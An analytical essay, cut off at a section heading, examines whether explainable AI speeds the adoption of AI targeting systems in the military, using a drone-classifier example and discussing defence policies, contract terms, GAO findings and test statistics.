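# Does making AI systems explainable speed their adoption in lethal military roles?

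## What explainability, traceability and adoption mean

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. The need for it grew with deep neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Even the engineers who build such a network usually cannot trace its outputs to reasons a person would recognise, so it is called opaque, or a "black box". The US military research agency DARPA began a programme on the problem in 2016. Armed forces now use AI for recruitment, logistics, surveillance and targeting.

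Officials and critics disagree about whether making AI explainable speeds its adoption in lethal roles. In June 2022 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced a plan for Responsible AI, the US Defense Department's term for its approach to applying its AI ethical principles. In *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), the office described the approach as "a journey to trust" that would help "develop and accelerate AI". Breaking Defense (2022) quoted the plan's drafters, who wanted people to stop viewing AI as "an enigmatic and incomprehensible technology" and to learn the strengths and limits of a "widely adopted and accepted" technology.

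By January 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had become less patient with checks on AI. Its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that such barriers now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy does not list explanation as a blocker, and one of its seven lead projects, on deterrence, must deliver "interpretable results", so the department's impatience with testing and certification need not extend to explanation.

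Some critics have the opposite worry, that explanations make AI weapons too appealing. Ferreira (2023) warned in *Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence to the Ethics of Automated Warfare* that AI weapons "may be more readily adopted due to XAI" (explainable AI) and then pass to governments with other values.

In an ordinary case, a drone films a road, and an image classifier (software that assigns labels to pictures) draws a box around one vehicle, labels it "missile launcher, 94%" and adds it to an officer's list of proposed targets. The vehicle could instead be a lorry carrying drainpipes, and the officer has perhaps a minute to decide. A buyer, a tester and a lawyer each had a chance to stop the software before it reached the officer.

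### Four properties that come apart

Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why the system gave a particular output, such as whether the label came from the tube on the vehicle's back or from the earth bank beside it. Traceability means keeping records of data, design, testing and operation that let others reconstruct how people built the system and what it did. For the drone, they would include the training photographs, the names of the people who labelled them, the software version that flew that day and the officer's response.

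Reliability is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions, whether or not anyone can explain how. The conditions matter because, as *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out, a target-recognition system might excel in clear weather and fail in fog.

Predictability concerns whether people can tell beforehand what a system will do in a particular circumstance, and with what effects. It is easily confused with reliability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, illustrated the difference with a landmine in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). A mine may go off every time a certain weight presses on it, and everyone may understand how it works, but nobody knows who will step on it or when.

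Sources define these terms differently. The US standards agency NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how it reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, links interpretability to the people operating a system and explainability to a technical account of how it works. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), which deals with imagery much like the drone's, extends traceability beyond logging and audit to how a result came about. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, complained in *Mystery Machines* of "significant ambiguity" over what it means for a military system to be predictable or understandable. Reasons and records are still worth distinguishing, because a ministry can pay for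 complete records without learning why the lorry was on the list.

The classifier could have any one of the four properties without the others. For example, a version that labels 97 of every 100 vehicles correctly in desert daylight would be reliable. It would lack the other three properties if the firm selling it had kept no usable records, nobody knew what in the picture the network responds to, and nobody could tell which vehicles it would get wrong.

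Another version might perform badly, but in a way crews have learned to expect. It labels nearly every long lorry a launcher, whatever the weather, so they discount those labels. They don't know why it does this and have no documents to consult. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares opaque military AI to a combat dog whose handler cannot inspect its mind but knows when it will behave and, just as usefully, when it will misbehave.

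A version with four written rules, on length, axles, engine heat and outline, would be explainable, because the officer could see which rule produced any label. The rules might still be poor, and their author might have left no notes. The officer also couldn't foresee what would be on the list by evening, because that depends on who drives past. A traceable version might come with every photograph, signature and flight log, so that an investigator could establish exactly which software and which people led to a strike. Its network might still make frequent mistakes that nobody could foresee or explain.

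Much of the dispute is about systems that are reliable but not explainable. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results are enough when a system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results. For example, a classifier meant to find launchers that had instead learned to spot earth banks would pass every test in which launchers stood beside earth banks.

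### Kinds of explanation and the people who use them

*Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) divides the field into systems built to be explainable from the start and finished systems with explanations added. The first kind uses a model simple enough to read, such as a chain of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few measurements. A tester can check every branch before anyone flies it, and a lawyer can see what the software counts as a launcher. Many older weapons work this way. The ICRC notes that some air defence systems fire when an incoming object matches a set trajectory and range of speeds.

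Simple models are often inadequate for tasks as complex as reading images, so engineers sometimes train a simple model to reproduce the outputs of an opaque network, then study the simple model instead. Marijan cautions that the result is an approximation and reports that some scholars dismiss much of this work as "ersatz understanding".

The best-known method for explaining image software is a heat map, which colours each pixel by its contribution to the label. This mainly helps engineers. The ICRC describes how a classifier that had learned from pictures of cats on chairs might label a chair as a cat. If the drone's classifier had learned to rely on earth banks in the same way, the map would highlight the bank, and the engineer could spot the fault and find better photographs. An officer with only a minute to spare gets less from the map. Wood recounts a case in which one photograph of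 a dog produced nearly identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

Explanations that show similar past cases require less technical knowledge. The software displays the training pictures closest to the one on the screen, and an operator who knows vehicles but not computing can judge whether they are really alike. A related method changes the input until the classifier changes its label. For example, removing the tube from the picture can change the label from "launcher" to "lorry". Testers can run thousands of such changes to find the classifier's limits, which a commander also needs to know before deciding where to use it.

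A confidence score, such as the "94%" in the example, is hardly an explanation, since it includes no reasons, but it is what operators and commanders are most likely to see. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes two tests of such a score, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches actual results. If the classifier assigns 90% to 200 vehicles and about 180 turn out to be launchers, the score is well calibrated; if only 110 do, it is badly overconfident. Discrimination is whether the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. A classifier that gave every flagged vehicle 90% and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but the officer could not use its scores to tell which vehicles it had misidentified.

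An explanation can also give reasons in ordinary language. Ferreira gives the example of a system that identifies an object as an aircraft and cites its colour, radar signature, altitude and speed. Large language models can now produce such explanations at any length, often as a step-by-step chain of reasoning. Commanders and lawyers can read them without training and put them on file. But the explanation may not match the computation behind the output. In the newsletter *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, projectvail warns that visible reasoning does not guarantee explainability.

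The most technical approach studies the model's internal activity. One early tool, MILAN, attached plain-language descriptions to individual neurons, the small computing units of an image network, so that engineers could audit them one at a time. This takes expertise, time and access to the model. Engineers have these, and an investigator might have them after a mistaken strike, but the officer using the system does not.

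Defence ministries know about these differences between readers. Mohan describes a 2020 project in which the Swedish Defence Research Agency set separate aims for end users, specialists and developers. End users need a working picture of how the system behaves, specialists look for tactics hidden in its behaviour, and developers hunt for bugs. The project also aimed to improve compliance with the rules of war. *The UK's AI Principles* likewise accept that the understanding required "will naturally differ" by role. Wood goes further, arguing that explanations chiefly serve designers and troubleshooters, while the people who deploy a system depend on long familiarity with it. If Wood is right, a contract may accurately call a system "explainable" even though the explanations never reach the officer who deploys it.

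### From decision support to autonomous weapon

A lethal role is any use of AI that contributes directly to an attack, from nominating targets to selecting and engaging them. The classifier on the officer's screen is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks options for a person who decides. If the same classifier is built into a munition that circles over the road and strikes whatever it labels a launcher, it is part of an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses essentially this definition and excludes decision-support systems. A weapon is still autonomous if a supervisor can stop it, because it will fire if the supervisor does nothing.

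The role determines who could read an explanation, and when. An officer who must approve each strike can at least look at one. A supervisor watching a fast defensive gun may have only seconds to do so. Wood observes that explanations have no value during the mission when a munition flies with no link to anyone, although engineers can still use them before and after it.

More autonomous weapons are not necessarily harder to explain, though. The ICRC cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 used automatic target recognition to advise a human operator. The 49 autonomous weapons generally ran on simple rules. Software that advises an officer may therefore be far harder to explain than a gun that shoots down missiles by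 itself.

### Three measures of adoption

Adoption is the movement of a system into service. One can measure it by time to fielding, by the number of units using the system, or by the range of tasks its users may give it. The Department of War strategy requires officials to track deployment speed, cycle times, adoption rates and usage, none of which measures the range of permitted tasks. It also calls for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of public release.

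The three measures can give different results for the same system, because explanation can delay adoption while spreading it to more units and limiting the permitted uses. Suppose an explanation tool for the classifier takes eight months to build and test, which delays fielding. Officers in twelve brigades then use the classifier, whereas only three brigades would have used the opaque version. The lawyers can now see how much the network depends on a vehicle's surroundings, so they forbid its use near towns.

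Usage figures also don't measure whether people use the system well. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, as with the drainpipes, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. The statistics would include both officers' decisions, and the mistaken acceptance would look like progress toward adoption.

### Five possible effects

Explanations could affect adoption in at least five ways. Several could hold for one system, at different stages of its life.

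1. Explanation helps a system pass approval. An approval step is any point at which somebody can refuse, delay or restrict a system: contract, test, legal review, senior approval or operator acceptance. If the effect is real, explainable systems should clear steps that comparable opaque ones fail or clear late. The same rule would keep other systems out. The campaign group Article 36 wants a legal requirement of "explicability" partly because it would prohibit some kinds of autonomous weapon.

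2. Explanation raises operators' use. The Indian Navy reasoned in 2020, on Mohan's account, that senior officers would be reluctant to adopt AI whose recommendations they did not trust. Explanations might supply that trust, but so might a long run of correct outputs, and a fair test has to separate the two. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) adds the complication that systems with explanations can be as opaque in practice as systems without them.

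3. Explanation makes lethal AI more acceptable politically. Here the audience is legislators, allies and the public, who will probably never see a heat map. Wood fears an "ethical check box" that lets armed forces deploy systems nobody can handle responsibly. Evidence for this effect would be politicians citing explainability when they fund a weapon or widen its tasks. Secrecy complicates the matter, since, as Marijan notes, armed forces are readier to explain systems to their own operators than to outsiders.

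4. Explanation adds cost and delay. Generating explanations takes computing power and time, Ferreira points out, and a model simple enough to read may be less accurate. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) accordingly treats explainability as one requirement among several, which buyers trade against efficiency and accuracy. The traces to look for are later fielding dates and programmes that dropped the requirement to save time.

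5. Explanation makes no difference, because other pressures decide. Boothby expects states that are fighting for survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant battlefield advantage, and *Trust by Design* (2025) finds military adoption already outpacing governance. The Department of War strategy states the priority outright: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On this view explainable and opaque classifiers would reach the same units at about the same time, and the officer would get whichever one was ready.

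## What defence policies and contracts require

The first step in approving the drone classifier is its contract, and the buyer who writes it has official principles to follow. The United States, NATO and Britain all ask for military AI that people can understand, or whose history they can reconstruct. China's published position is more about human control. The policies range in force from an order to ministry staff to a diplomatic statement.

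| Policy | What it asks for | Who must act | Force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Ethical Principles (2020) | Traceability, with an "appropriate understanding" | The whole Defense Department | Internal policy, with no pass mark | Current |
| US Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (2022) | Tools and processes for applying the principles | Named offices, the armed services and defence agencies | Assigned tasks; supplementary guidance for buyers | Current, beneath a newer strategy that puts speed first |
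| NATO Principles of Responsible Use (2021) | Both | Allied governments and NATO bodies | Political commitment | Current |
| UK principles (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Records mostly compulsory, explanations mostly recommended | Ministry staff, and suppliers through their contracts | Directive that allows exceptions | Main framework, with a review due by November |
| China's position paper on military AI (2021) | Reliability and human control | All states | Diplomatic statement | No known repeal |

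### Five policies

The US Secretary of Defense adopted the AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. There are five: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Explainable" is not on the list. The traceability principle calls for relevant personnel to understand the technology appropriately, and for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Most of that is record-keeping, which the classifier's maker could do without being able to explain a single label. (Directive 3000.09, the department's separate rule on autonomous weapons, does use the word "explainable".)

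The Pathway followed in June 2022, splitting the work of applying the principles into 64 "lines of effort" and assigning them to particular offices. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, still treats both documents as current. The Pentagon's central AI office, the CDAO, writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out with staff and money they have to find themselves.

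In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO committed itself and its members to six principles, which explicitly include explainability and cover any AI application they develop or consider deploying. Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the commitment that applications "will be appropriately understandable and transparent", including through reviews of methods, sources and procedures. No court enforces the principles, and each government decides how to apply them at home. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) describes a forum to help members do so. NATO has since restated the principles in a revised strategy, and NIF (2026), the alliance's venture capital fund, appends them to its investment strategy.

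Britain's policy is the most detailed. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence published five principles. One of them, "understanding", requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. The ministry then turned the principles into a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), which makes most record-keeping compulsory ("must") but treats most explanation as good practice ("should"). Staff must record where data came from, starting at the point of collection, and keep any data that influences the output under version control. Every model for real-world use must come with enough information for others to judge the risks of using it, although the directive only recommends that this include assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Staff must also work out how much each group of people needs to understand, but the directive only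 recommends giving them an explanation of the system's outputs.

The MOD was less strict about explanations because it accepts that even a network's designers may be unable to give them. It concluded, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems," and relied on testing instead. An opaque classifier could therefore pass if its results were good enough.

JSP 936 also uses "traceability" in a narrower, engineering sense. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "detect launchers at three kilometres" to the code that implements it, and back. The MOD acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this link, because no single line of code does the detecting. The developer must instead show that the training method and data together meet the intent of the requirement. For systems with major risks, the MOD also wants a record of why the team chose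 AI over existing technology.

The MOD calls its AI directive, JSP 936, "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that cannot comply may depart from it if they assess and manage the extra risk, but the directive forbids AI in applications that "will simply present too much risk". In 2025 the MOD still called JSP 936 its principal policy framework for AI. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says that each of the ministry's major organisations now has a senior officer responsible for compliance. *Supporting Resources*, a guide for defence AI teams, says that the accompanying risk toolkit is not public, so outsiders can follow only part of the process.

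In a 2021 position paper for the UN talks on conventional weapons, China asked states to make military AI more reliable and controllable, keep weapons under human control, train operators and hold people accountable. It did not ask for explanations. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls on developers to improve explainability and to build AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but that passage concerns AI in general. On military AI, the initiative mainly urges major powers to be prudent. Neither document shows what the Chinese armed forces write into their own contracts.

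### Speed as a stated aim

The Pathway openly states that speed is a goal. In GAO's summary, Responsible AI builds trust, which overcomes "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speeds adoption. Writing about its allies, the MOD similarly argues that processes that build trust help to "eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and let decision-makers "move faster". It also rejects the idea that ethics is a barrier to innovation.

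Neither NATO's principles nor China's 2021 paper presents explainability as a way to speed deployment. NATO regards its principles as a common baseline for trust and for allied forces working together, and applies them to autonomous systems as well. China's paper is about restraint and warns major powers against seeking absolute military advantage through AI.

None of this is evidence that Responsible AI sped up adoption, though hesitation plausibly slows it down. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of many potential defence AI systems to uncertainty about development, testing, assurance, acquisitions, processes and requirements. Better records might settle a tester's doubts about the drone classifier, but they would do little for a buyer who doesn't know which contracting rules apply.

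The spread of military AI since 2022 doesn't show whether Responsible AI requirements speed adoption either. The US defence department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO, but commercial models improved greatly and budgets grew over the same years. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, put the department's request for AI at about $1.8 billion for 2025 and its portfolio for AI and autonomy at $13.4 billion for 2026. The two figures cover different things, but funding plainly went up. Crediting Responsible AI with any of the growth would require comparing similar systems bought with and without its requirements.

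### From principle to contract term

The American, NATO and British principles all depend on the word "appropriate", but none sets a threshold for it. A supplier can hardly fail to provide "appropriate understanding" until someone specifies who must understand what, and a contract is the natural place to do that.

In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued Responsible AI Guidelines that turn the principles into questions for officials and contractors to answer during planning, development and deployment. The questions cover who owns the data and where it came from, who may approve a change to the system, and how the team will go back to an earlier version if something breaks. A buyer could turn the answers into contract terms. The CDAO's 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit built on these guidelines and includes a stage called "Log for Traceability".

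Buyers can largely decide for themselves whether to do so. Lugo and Davis invented an AI programme and a conventional software programme, then followed both through the planning documents and reviews of the department's main route for buying software. The rules gave consistent guidance on cybersecurity and on building software in modules, but weak guidance or none on training data, model traceability, retraining and declining performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but programme offices had to find and interpret these for themselves. On this evidence, a buyer could complete the core paperwork for the drone classifier without asking who labelled the photographs. Because the programmes were invented, the study does not show how often real buyers make that mistake.

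The Pathway assigned the CDAO to produce an Acquisition Toolkit with standard wording for solicitations and ready-made clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reported that the toolkit was still under development in September 2025, more than three years after the Pathway assigned it. Ready-made clauses therefore can't have contributed much to any effect the Pathway has had on the speed of contracts.

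For the drone classifier, the clauses would start with documentation of data and design. The supplier would describe the training photographs, the labelling and the main design choices, so a tester could see if every photograph was taken in the desert in daylight. The MOD requires its teams to document where training and test data came from, including data from suppliers. Its newer handbook for AI teams has templates for this, which the lawyer Whittaker describes in *AI and Defence*. A short "model card" records a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and a "system card" covers the risks of the larger system around it.

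To record what happens after delivery, the contract would require the software to log each image with its label, the confidence score, the software version and the officer's response. An investigator needs the version to rerun the same classifier on the same image. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the contract also has to specify who keeps the logs and for how long.

Rights to data and models determine what the buyer may do with this material. Without them, a ministry might hold the classifier's outputs but be unable to show them to an ally or hire another firm to retrain the network. Officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, told GAO that they could not share an AI system's damage assessments with state and federal partners because they had not obtained the necessary rights when they awarded the contract. Some officials with more established programmes thought the government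 should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms. In Britain, the MOD recommends but does not require contract terms on access to data and algorithms and on who owns them.

Testers also need access to the system, preferably before the ministry commits to buying it. Under US government-wide guidance from April 2025, which GAO used as its benchmark, agencies should run independent tests on data that resembles the data in real use and that the vendor cannot see. Otherwise the vendor could tune the classifier to the test photographs. The guidance exempts national security systems, which include weapons, so the drone's buyer would have to add a testing clause to the contract on its own initiative.

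The last contract term covers notice of model changes. Suppose a new version of the classifier recognises lorries better but no longer recognises one type of launcher. If the supplier installs it without notice, the test results on file will describe the previous version. The MOD requires fresh tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, and testers can run them only if they know about the update.

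None of these terms would give the officer an explanation. The buyer would need to specify one and say how it will be judged. A clause might require the screen to display the three most similar training pictures within two seconds, and require that officers who use this display catch more false labels than officers who don't. Such a clause is harder to write than one about records, because an auditor can check whether a file exists but needs an experiment to find out whether an explanation helps.

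### Thirteen purchases

For its April 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four US agencies, reading 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. Two of the 13 were for lethal roles. Maven analyses imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess, and Cyclops is targeting software for the XM-30, an army combat vehicle. The others included chatbots, airport face matching and another army project, Linchpin. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they aren't representative of federal AI purchases.

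In Maven's case, adoption came before good contract terms. Officials told GAO that the department first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries, because the contracts had not properly specified them. Later contracts had more specific terms on data rights, and officials were adding measures of model performance. Even after a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, officials still wanted more training in how to write data-rights clauses.

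GAO describes no case in which an agency refused a system because nobody could explain it. The army turned down a supplier on the XM-30 because of the price. In one proposal, the AI licence cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped software that screened survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost.

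Thirteen purchases can't show that such refusals never happen. The agencies might not know whether they do, because GAO found that they were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including discontinued ones. Officials at all of the agencies said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own.

The form of a contract also affects its terms. The Defense Department often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed four with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Such agreements give both sides more freedom, but they may lack the standard protections of an ordinary contract, and officials have to decide which to add. GAO had earlier found that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

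### Costs, trade secrets and small firms

According to the minutes of the British ministry's ethics panel, "Responsible AI is not free", and the panel's list of things to budget for, in MOD (2024), includes training, skills and technical assurance. All five agencies that GAO asked were short of people such as data scientists and software engineers, and officials at one cybersecurity programme said the shortage had delayed their purchasing. A ministry that demands full documentation also needs staff who can understand it. Officials on Linchpin said that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the infrastructure it will need for years afterwards. Those later costs would include storing the drone's logs and retesting every new version.

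The classifier's supplier may want to keep the training data and the network's internal settings secret, because they may be the most valuable things it owns and it may have licensed part of them from someone else. The MOD tells staff to take intellectual property, security and privacy into account, and to find another route to "sufficient understanding" where they can't have full visibility. For instance, tests with altered pictures could reveal that the classifier depends on earth banks, even if the testers can't see inside the network, but they would not reveal who labelled the photographs.

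The problem is worse when a ministry rents AI instead of buying it. Most of the contracts that GAO studied in depth were for services, often with the vendor supplying AI outputs on an ongoing basis. The buyer probably has the most bargaining power before it signs, because afterwards it may depend on a model that only the supplier can inspect. GAO had previously reported that missing data rights for weapons reduced their readiness and made them more expensive to maintain.

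Documentation is likely to burden small firms most. Suppose the records for the classifier take two people six months. That is a tenth of a year's work for a firm of ten people, but only 0.02% for a firm of 5,000. Small firms also tend to build on other people's models. The MOD wants suppliers who use third-party software to make a compelling case that it has not undermined confidence in the result, but a start-up that adapted a downloaded image network can't describe training photographs it never saw. The flexible agreements that the Pentagon favours can help newcomers, partly by relaxing terms on intellectual property and accounting, though an investigator may later need those terms. Maven's officials partly avoided the problem by giving several vendors small contracts and testing their products before committing to a larger purchase. A small firm could then prove that its software works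 before paying for a full set of records.

### When a requirement saves time

Even a costly requirement can speed adoption if it prevents a longer delay later. Suppose that a requirement adds d months to a programme and cuts the chance of rejection from p to q, and that a rejection costs r months. The average delay is p × r months without the requirement and d + q × r months with it. The requirement therefore saves time when:

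d < (p − q) × r

In an invented example, requiring full records and an explanation display adds 4 months to the drone classifier's schedule but cuts its chance of rejection from 50% to 20%. If a rejection means holding a new competition and losing 18 months, the requirement avoids an average of 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 months of delay, so the classifier arrives 1.4 months sooner on average. If fixing the problem and resubmitting takes the supplier only 6 months, the requirement avoids an average of 1.8 months of delay, and the classifier arrives 2.2 months later on average. The requirement breaks even if a rejection delays the classifier by a little over 13 months.

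This assumes that a system fails only once. If it had the same chance of rejection, p, at every attempt, the average number of rejections would be p ÷ (1 − p), which is 1 without the requirement and 0.25 with it. If each rejection caused a 6-month delay, the requirement would avoid 4.5 months of delay and add 4 months of work, so the result for the 6-month case would change from a net loss of time to a gain of half a month.

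The formula also assumes that records make rejection less likely. Britain's approval rules suggest one way they could. The MOD sends projects with minor or moderate ethical risk to their own organisation for approval, major ones to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones to one of the ministry's top officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating reflects the risk that remains once safeguards are working, so a team with good evidence for its safeguards might get a lower rating and an easier approval. But records can also expose faults. A tester who learned that all the training photographs came from the desert might refuse a classifier that would otherwise have passed. In that case q is higher than p and the requirement can only cause delay, though the refusal may well be the right decision.

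GAO's April review does not measure d, p or q, and offers only clues about r. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, so a rejection that forced the buyer to start again could add 24 months. Maven delivers software in 90-day cycles, so a fault found in one cycle might add only three months. With the same invented values for d, p and q, and a single rejection, the requirement would save about three months in the first case and lose about three in the second. The requirement is therefore harder to defend on grounds of speed when a ministry can replace a rejected system quickly.

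## Testing and certifying opaque systems

After the contract is awarded, testers evaluate the drone classifier. They usually start from written conditions of use, then run laboratory tests, simulations and field trials before a certification decision, and continue their work while the system is in service. At each stage they can examine how often the classifier fails, why it fails, or both.

The Pentagon has written guidance for two kinds of testing. Developmental testing, covered by the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), looks for faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. Operational testing, governed by *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), checks whether ordinary units can use the system in realistic conditions. The manual says evaluators should consider interpretability, among other things, but sets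 no pass mark for it. The guidebook goes further and argues that good scores aren't enough. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they need assurance that a model decides "for the right reasons" and isn't just "getting lucky".

### Conditions of use and laboratory tests

Testers start by writing down where and how the system will work. For the drone, that might be daylight, open desert, flight below 2,000 metres and vehicles longer than six metres. They base the first draft of these conditions on the mission, so they don't need an explanation of the model to write it. They also choose what to measure, which is difficult because technical measures of a model may not reflect its performance in operations, as the think tank CNAS (2025) cautions. For instance, an engineer may report average accuracy across all vehicles when the officer wants to know how many objects will be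 wrongly listed as launchers each hour.

In the laboratory, testers run the classifier on pictures whose contents they know. The manual requires an independent set of test pictures that developers never see and that don't appear in the training data. Some must come from unfamiliar conditions. Testers also have access to the training data, so they can judge how much the two sets differ.

Even when nobody knows the correct label for a picture, testers can know how a change to the picture should affect the label. For example, darkening a photograph slightly should not change the label from "lorry" to "launcher". The guidebook recommends this technique, called metamorphic testing, which works even on a completely opaque network. Its weakness is that testers have to think of the right change to try.

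### How many trials are enough

Suppose the classifier mislabels a lorry as a launcher with probability p, and each lorry is an independent trial. The chance that it gets through n lorries without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, testers set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so:

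p ≈ 3/n

Testing the classifier on about 300 lorries without an error therefore shows a failure rate below 1%, and testing it on about 3,000 without an error shows a rate below 0.1%. A single error raises the number of lorries needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and two errors raise it to 628. These tests measure only how often the classifier mistakes lorries for launchers. To show that it also misses fewer than 1% of real launchers, testers need to run it on another 300 launchers without an error.

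Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is good enough depends on how many lorries the drone films. If it films 2,000 a day, the system could put 20 of them on the officer's list of launchers by mistake.

The calculation is the same for a neural network, a set of written rules or a trained dog, which is the best argument for judging opaque systems by results. But it assumes, among other things, that the trials are independent, and this assumption is easy to break. Video frames of the same lorry are not independent, so a test that used 300 frames of ten vehicles may have an effective sample size closer to ten. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%, at 95% confidence.

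The other assumption is that test conditions resemble those in use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics. Repeated tuning can make this worse by fitting the model to the test location. Suppose the classifier passes 300 desert trials, and its unit then flies a fifth of its missions over forest. The desert result puts no limit on the forest error rate, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about 21%, almost all of it from the forest missions.

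Enemy deception breaks the same assumption more thoroughly, because an enemy looks for inputs that make the system fail instead of supplying typical ones. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested a civilian version in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They pasted objects that image classifiers had recognised correctly onto new backgrounds chosen to mislead them, and the classifiers failed up to 87.5% of the time. An army that learned about the earth banks could build them beside lorries and flatten them beside launchers. The manual therefore requires attempts to fool the system and corrupt its data, but passing these tests shows only that the system withstood the tricks the testers tried.

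### Finding out what a classifier relies on

An explanation can reveal a fault that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose the drone classifier labels every lorry beside an earth bank a launcher, but only one lorry in 500 on the test range is near a bank. The chance that a test of 300 lorries includes none of these is (499/500)³⁰⁰, or about 55%, so the classifier would get a perfect score more often than not. Near the front, where crews dig in their vehicles, perhaps one lorry in five is beside a bank, and the classifier would mislabel 20% of lorries as launchers. A heat map of a single launcher photograph might have exposed the fault, if the map was accurate.

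Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran an experiment much like this in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted it. After they saw which parts of each picture had driven the label, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. LIME, the method used to identify those parts, makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends it as a diagnostic tool. However, snow is an easy cue to spot, and the researchers had planted the fault.

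The same fault arose by accident in a medical system. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained one network on X-rays from two of the systems, where pneumonia rates were 34.2% and 1.2%. The network could therefore do well partly by recognising where an X-ray came from, and a network trained to identify the source was right more than 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the familiar hospitals and 0.815 on those from the third system. Ordinary testing on the third system's X-rays revealed the drop. Heat maps then helped identify the cause by highlighting places such as the corner where technicians put a metal marker.

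The most famous military example is probably a legend. In the usual version, the US army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. It seemed to work perfectly until somebody noticed that the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Gwern Branwen, who collected versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found that they disagree on basic details and could not trace them to any real project. The X-ray study is much better evidence that a network can appear to work while relying on the wrong feature.

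When testers find such a fault, they can narrow the system's conditions of use instead of rejecting it. For example, they can bar the classifier from dug-in positions until the supplier retrains it. Without knowing the cause, they might have to bar it from the whole front. So an explanation can get a flawed system into service sooner, although for fewer tasks.

### Explanations that mislead

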